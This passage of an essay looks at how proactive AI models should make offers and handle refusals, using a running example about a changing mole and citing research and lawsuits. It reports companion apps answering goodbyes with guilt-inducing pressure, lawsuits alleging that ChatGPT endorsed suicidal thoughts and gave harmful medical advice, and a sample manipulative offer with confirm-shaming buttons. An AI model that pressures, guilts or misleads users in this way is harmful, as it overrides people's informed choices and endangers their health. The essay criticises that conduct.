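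OpenAI has since announced protections that do more than refer a person to help. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that parents could receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive notifications. These alerts can bring in someone else even if the person in trouble does nothing at that moment. They suggest that a company can offer more than referrals without too great a burden, though they don't prove that the earlier protection was inadequate.

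Later lawsuits mostly make claims that the number of referrals would not rebut. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

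The suit closest to Ana's case concerns physical illness. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Suppose ChatGPT also told him several times to see a doctor. Those statements would help OpenAI if he ignored clear advice, but not if the rest of the conversation persuaded him that he could wait.

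## How an AI should make an offer and respond to a refusal

Ana's assistant could have explained in two more sentences what a changing mole can mean. But even a clear message can fail, since people sometimes refuse unrequested help because they resent it.

### How people react to unasked help

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 761 full-time American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, while others read that a message offering it had popped up. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence."

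Unasked help felt more threatening than requested help, by about 0.8 standard deviations when it came from the colleague and about 0.24 when it came from ChatGPT. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT mostly because people found it somewhat threatening even when they had asked for its help. In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint. One version offered to work on some ideas and waited for an answer, while another attached a draft without asking. Both felt more threatening than requested help, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. There was no clear difference between the two, and so no sign that asking permission made unasked help less threatening.

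Participants were also less willing to accept help they hadn't asked for. This finding is weaker than it looks, since someone who has just asked for help presumably wants it. The threat may also be smaller for Ana, because a mole, unlike a presentation, doesn't show how good someone is at their job. An offer to help with her drinking would be closer to the experiment. Still, the results suggest that another way to misread a log is to take "no" as a rejection of the remedy when the person may be rejecting what the offer implies about them.

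How specific the offer is also matters. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on smart glasses and offers unprompted help, such as bus times when the wearer approaches a stop. Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of their daily lives, then rated the help that ProAgent and rival systems generated from the recordings. 75% found ProAgent's help useful, and 85% said they would use the system. They liked the rivals less, partly because those systems often asked whether they needed help instead of giving the arrival time or price they wanted.

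The group was small and young, and few people mind learning when a bus will come. But the preference makes sense for Ana too, because "Do you need help with your skin?" would leave her to work out what might be wrong. The volunteers thought help was welcome for only 2.8 minutes on average, but Ana has more time than someone at a bus stop, so the assistant can wait until she is likely to read about her mole.

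### What current systems do with a no

Users usually cannot tell from a conversation whether their refusal will have any effect. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, looked for the answer in the code of twelve open-source projects, including four AI companions and four assistants. They read the code without running it, and commercial products may work differently. They found that a "no" could be anything from binding to merely advisory:

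| System | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|
| N.E.K.O, a companion | If the user turns down a mini-game, the next invitation comes later |
| Leon, an assistant | A model judges whether the reply was a refusal, and if so the system makes similar suggestions less often |
| GAIA, an assistant | The prompt instructs the model not to repeat declined offers, which works only if the model obeys |
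| Miru, a companion | The system adds the user's response to its record of the relationship |

All four have weaknesses. Leon could mistake a "maybe later" that means no for a postponement, or the reverse. A model that ignored GAIA's instruction only one time in a hundred would still repeat some declined offers. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows Miru's users what it has recorded about their refusals.

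Systems also differ in when they make contact. GAIA acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking, so it would probably never have mentioned Ana's mole. The companion add-on dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone, unless the model outputs a marker for doing nothing. Miru's prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. If a health assistant treated silence that way, it might respond to Ana's busy week as if she were upset with it.

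Saying goodbye to an AI is also a refusal, because the person is declining to keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test in which a language model chatted with six popular companion apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps together answered 37% of goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. Their rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can evidently operate without pressuring users to stay.

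Pressure to stay kept people talking in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" from a chatbot sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 for those who got a plain goodbye. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative farewell, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

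### OpenAI's published rules

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". It also promised users of products such as ChatGPT "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". Access alone would not have helped Ana much, since she could have asked about her mole at any time but did not know there was anything to ask.

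OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles for AI agents, added in September 2025, that are also relevant to offers. An agent should act only within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should minimize and disclose irreversible actions. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false premises, which seems relevant if Ana replies, "No thanks, I don't care how it looks." An assistant that accepts this answer without comment leaves her with a mistake it could correct in one sentence.

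OpenAI also reported in March 2026 that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in one of its models. Such phrases make people curious by holding something back, much like the companion apps' most effective farewell.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom among the things the Spec is meant to define. But OpenAI also describes the Spec as partly a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way. The rule about irreversible actions covers only what the assistant does. If Ana waits a year, the result may be just as irreversible, even though the assistant has done nothing.

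### Whether to make the offer

Before sending anything, the assistant should check that Ana could get the remedy. It can look up whether a nearby clinic has appointments, what her insurance covers and roughly what she would pay. If she would have to miss a rent payment to afford the visit, the assistant should look for a free clinic first.

It should also consider what else it is sending her. Suppose it finds 200 possible remedies in a year, ten of which matter a great deal. If it sends them all and she reads one in ten, she will read about one important offer. If it sends only the best 20, including nine of the important ones, and she reads 70% of them, she will read about six. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues removed the filters that kept their glasses from giving repetitive or poorly timed help, the number of reminders nearly doubled, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

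The assistant can avoid some unwanted offers by asking Ana general questions when she installs it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of preference that these questions could cover: when to interrupt, which areas of life matter most, how much the assistant may do without asking, how it should phrase things, and how all this should vary from place to place. Nobody can anticipate every case, so Ana should be able to change her answers easily.

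### Two versions of Ana's message

A poor version might read:

> Hey Ana! I spotted something on your shoulder that you'll want to know about. Skin problems can be deadly, and the people who love you need you healthy. Dr. Moss has only two openings left this week. Shall I grab one?
>
> *Yes, protect my health* / *No, I'll take my chances*

A better one might read:

> The mole on your left shoulder has changed shape and color since March. About 3 in 100 people who get this message have melanoma, a skin cancer that doctors can usually cure if they find it early. I can't tell from photos whether you do, but a dermatologist can check. I'd recommend going. With your insurance, the visit should cost about $40. The clinic pays the company that makes me $15 if you book through me, but you can also call it yourself. Waiting a week or two is unlikely to matter. Waiting for months could.
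>
> *Book a visit* / *I'll arrange it myself* / *Ask me in a week* / *No* / *No, and don't bring up my skin again*

The poor version opens without saying what the assistant noticed, so Ana has to reply to find out. She could easily take "something on your shoulder" to be a blemish. The better version starts with the mole and names the disease it might be.

"Can be deadly" is true but gives Ana no idea of her own risk. To see where a figure like 3 in 100 might come from, suppose 100,000 people use the assistant and 200 of them have a melanoma in their photos. The assistant detects 90% of the melanomas, or 180, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, or 4,990 people. Of the 5,170 people who get the message, 180 have melanoma, which is about 3 in 100. The company could truthfully advertise that its assistant catches 90% of melanomas, but if Ana saw only that number, she might think she almost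 certainly had cancer.

The line about people who love her adds guilt but no information about the mole. The two remaining openings may be real, but the clinic will have others next week, so they create a false deadline. The better version states the medical deadline, which is the one that matters.

The poor version leaves out the price and the clinic's payment to the company. The payment matters because it gives the company a reason to recommend visits she doesn't need. If the $15 made her suspicious, she could call the clinic herself or ask another doctor.

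The buttons in the poor version make her insult herself to decline. De Freitas and colleagues call this "confirm-shaming" and give the example of a button labeled "No, I like paying full price". The better version has plain labels and offers more choices than "yes" and "no", which leave out several common answers.

Neutral wording can include a recommendation. A doctor who thinks a patient should have a test ought to say so, and the assistant's opinion may help Ana too. The wording is neutral if the company would have chosen the same facts and tone if it had earned nothing from her visit.

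If the company also wants to keep Ana's photos, it should ask her separately. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* that European data protection law requires consent for each purpose and lets people withdraw it at any time. They add that withdrawing may achieve little once a company has trained a model on the data, because removing the data's influence is very difficult. Ana can cancel a visit until the day before, but if the company trains a model on her photos, she may never be able to undo that.

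### No, not now and never

Each of Ana's possible answers calls for a different response:

- If she taps "No", the assistant should accept it and not make the same offer again unless something relevant changes. It can invite her to give a reason, but she should not have to.
- "Ask me in a week" postpones the decision, so the assistant should ask again on that day. If she keeps postponing, it could ask whether she would prefer to choose a date herself or drop the matter.
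- "I'll arrange it myself" means that she wants the remedy. One reminder a few weeks later seems reasonable.
- "Don't bring up my skin again" covers more than this mole, so the assistant should tell her what it will stop mentioning and where she can reverse the setting.
- If she doesn't answer, the assistant should try once more at a time when she usually reads her messages. After that, it could leave the offer on a list she can open whenever she likes, without sending notifications.

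The hardest case is when a new danger appears after someone has told the assistant never to raise a subject. Suppose Ana has told the assistant not to mention her skin, and three months later the mole starts to bleed. Ideally, the assistant would have asked her at the time whether she wanted an exception for serious changes. If she said no, it should stay silent, because otherwise its promise was worthless. If it never asked, a single message seems justified, since she may not have had anything like this in mind.

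The log should distinguish these answers. It should also include the exact message, when it arrived and whether Ana opened it, because a reader can't interpret "declined" without knowing what she was offered. The assistant should not add guesses such as "not interested in her health". Feng and colleagues describe GAIA as treating the user's own statements as evidence but not the assistant's claims, which prevents the assistant's guesses from being treated as facts about the user. Miru, by contrast, stores impressions that the model forms in conversation.

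An AI should usually record a refusal as applying only to the situation in which the user gave it. When someone tells ProAgent that they don't want a reminder, it stores the place and situation along with the answer. A user might refuse bus times at a stop they only walk past and still want them elsewhere. Using these records reduced false detections by 5.8%. Similarly, if Ana turns down a visit during her busiest month at work, the assistant should not infer that she never wants to see a dermatologist.

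Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as enforced rules instead of prompt instructions. They examined a memory component, Ombre Brain, in which memories fade over time unless they are important, emotional or often recalled. A refusal such as "don't ask again" should not fade because nobody has mentioned it lately, though fading might suit a companion that chats about old vacations. Users should also be able to see and delete what an assistant has stored about their refusals. Deletion must do more than it does in some current systems, such as Leon, which keeps deleted records for a retention period before removing them permanently.

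### When to ask again

A new fact justifies asking again if it could reasonably change the person's answer. If Ana said no because the visit cost $300, the AI has a good reason to write to her when a free clinic opens nearby, but not if she said no because she hates being examined. A further change in the mole is a good reason in either case. A new slogan or a larger payment from the clinic is not a good reason, because neither affects whether she would benefit from going.

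The assistant also has to avoid mistaking an error in its estimate for a change in Ana's risk. Suppose it estimates her risk from a new photo every week and asks again whenever the estimate is at least double what it was when she said no. If blurry photos and bad lighting cause a false doubling in 2% of weeks, and errors in different weeks are unrelated, it has a 65% chance of bothering her needlessly at least once in a year (1 − 0.98⁵²). Waiting for two high estimates in a row would cut this to about 2%. The extra week would rarely matter for a mole, though it could for something that gets worse within hours.

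When the assistant asks again, it should start with the earlier answer and what has changed since: "You said no to a skin check in May. Since then, the mole has grown by about a third." Ana can then see why it is asking again and doesn't have to repeat her reasons for saying no.

### More care when more is at stake

The assistant should take more trouble over an offer when the harm would be serious and hard to undo. This mostly means making sure that Ana has received and understood the offer, not pushing her harder to accept it. Three examples show how the response might vary:

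| Problem | If Ana says nothing | If Ana says no |
|---|---|---|
| A store charged her $12 twice | Claim the refund and tell her afterward | Withdraw the claim |
| Her mole has changed | Try once more, then leave the offer on her list | Accept it, after correcting any obvious mistake |
| Her watch detects signs of a heart attack | Call her, then call for an ambulance | Check once that she understood, then offer to connect her to a nurse |

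Silence means something different in the last row. Someone who doesn't answer a message about a mole is probably busy, but someone having a heart attack may be unconscious, so it would be absurd to treat their silence as a refusal.

The assistant should also consider what accepting would commit Ana to. If it recommends that she have an operation or move her savings, it should take as much care over a "yes" as over a "no". A skin check commits her to almost nothing, so one tap is enough to accept it, but refusing it becomes harder to undo as the months pass.

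### Opt-in, opt-out and required choice

An assistant can wait for Ana to accept a remedy (opt-in), apply it unless she objects (opt-out), or insist on an answer (required choice). Defaults have large effects on pension enrollment, where contributions are deducted from a person's paycheck whether or not they are paying attention. Defaults may have less effect on skin checks, because Ana has to turn up for one, so the pension results don't show that an assistant should make every good remedy opt-out.

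Suppose 500 users with moles like hers never answer the message. Under opt-in, none of them gets a visit. If the assistant books visits for all of them and a fifth turn up, 100 more people see a dermatologist, but the other 400 miss appointments that other patients could have used. The 100 visits might still justify this if appointments are plentiful, but they usually aren't.

Opt-out works best for remedies that are cheap, safe, easy to reverse and effective without any help from the person, such as claiming a refund for a duplicate charge or installing a security update overnight. Almost everybody wants these things, and asking about each one uses up attention that Ana could give to her mole. If the assistant gets the refund without asking, her log also contains one fewer remedy that somebody could later blame her for missing. In Harari and Amir's second experiment, workers did not find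 a finished draft clearly more threatening than an offer of one.

The main objection is that an assistant with this permission may gradually take over decisions its user would have liked to make. A company could describe a profitable subscription as "cheap and safe", and a hundred small charges can add up to a large one. Ana should therefore grant the permission herself and set its limits. She might allow anything free and reversible, and up to $20 a month for everything else, but nothing that pays the company. The assistant could send her a monthly list of what it did, with a button to undo each item.

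Requiring a choice works better for the decision about Ana's mole. The stakes are high, people have different reasons for saying no, and the visit needs her cooperation anyway. The assistant could ask for an answer before starting her next task, as long as it accepts "ask me in a week." Requiring a choice worked well at the company whose new employees had to return a pension form, but they had to do it only once. If the assistant required a choice two hundred times a year, Ana would soon tap whatever cleared the screen. The question should also never block an urgent task, such as getting directions to the airport, because she might agree to a visit just to get past it.

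### When information becomes pressure

Explaining more in an offer makes a refusal better informed, but it may also make refusing harder. If an assistant followed the rule in *Truman v. Thomas* and explained the danger of skipping a safe test only after a refusal, Ana would tap "No" and immediately get another message about cancer. That might feel to her much like a companion app adding "one more thing" after a user says goodbye.

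The assistant can mostly avoid this by putting the essential facts in the offer. If it has to add something after a refusal, it should accept the refusal in the same message: "I won't book a visit. I should have mentioned that this could be cancer, in case that changes your mind." Ana doesn't have to reply, and the assistant hasn't held anything back to keep her talking.

A message that mentions cancer will still frighten some people into going, which is not necessarily a problem. If Ana books a visit because she has learned that she might have melanoma, she is responding to a good reason. Pressure is more worrying when it comes from something other than the facts, such as guilt, repeated messages or the thought that her family can see her answer. The assistant can leave these out and still tell her everything she needs to know. It can also include facts that favor waiting, such as that 97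 in 100 people who get the message don't have melanoma.

However, good wording can't remove the burden Velleman described of having to justify what used to be a given, and may even add to it. If Ana gets the poor message and says no, she can later explain that she thought it was about a blemish. She has no such excuse after the better message. Keeping her answers private helps, but she may still have to justify her decision to herself.

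Some of this conflict is unavoidable, and how to settle it depends on the remedy. Ana should get the facts about her changing mole even if they make it uncomfortable to refuse, because otherwise she could die of something she had never heard of. For a harmless birthmark like Noor's, it is usually better not to make the offer. For cases in between, the assistant could send a short message with more detail one tap away. But the first message should state the main danger, since a person who doesn't know that her mole could be cancer has little reason to tap.

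### Why acceptance rates are a poor test

A company that judges its offers by how many people accept them may choose a worse one. Suppose it sends the poor message to 1,000 users and the better one to another 1,000. The poor message leads 500 people to book, of whom 300 would still want the visit after thinking it over. The better message leads 400 to book, of whom 380 would still want it. The poor message produces 100 more bookings but 80 fewer visits that people want.

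In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people sent about 16 times as many messages after "one more thing" as after a plain goodbye, but enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In the conversations the researchers read, many people seemed to reply just to be polite. In their final study, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app, which a company would miss if it tracked only the next few minutes.

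Acceptance rates also depend on what an assistant offers. If 60% of people accept a pizza coupon and 15% accept a skin check, an assistant that aims for a high rate will send more coupons. Under opt-out, the rate can approach 100% because people who never saw the offer count as accepting it. A low rate doesn't prove that an offer was good either, since the message may just have been confusing.

Satisfaction surveys are somewhat better, but people can be satisfied with an assistant that never tells them anything unpleasant. Asking them months later whether they made the right choice is also unreliable, because 97 of every 100 people who get Ana's message don't have melanoma. Most of those who decline will be glad they saved $40 and a morning, and some who went may feel they wasted their time, even if going was sensible given what they knew.

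It would be better to survey a small sample of people, both those who said yes and those who said no, a day or two after they answer and before anyone knows the outcome. The company could ask whether they had the information they wanted, whether they felt pushed and whether they would give the same answer again. The most useful question may be "What did you think the message was about?" If someone said no thinking it was about their looks, they didn't understand that they were being offered a cancer check, so their answer shouldn't be counted as refusing one.
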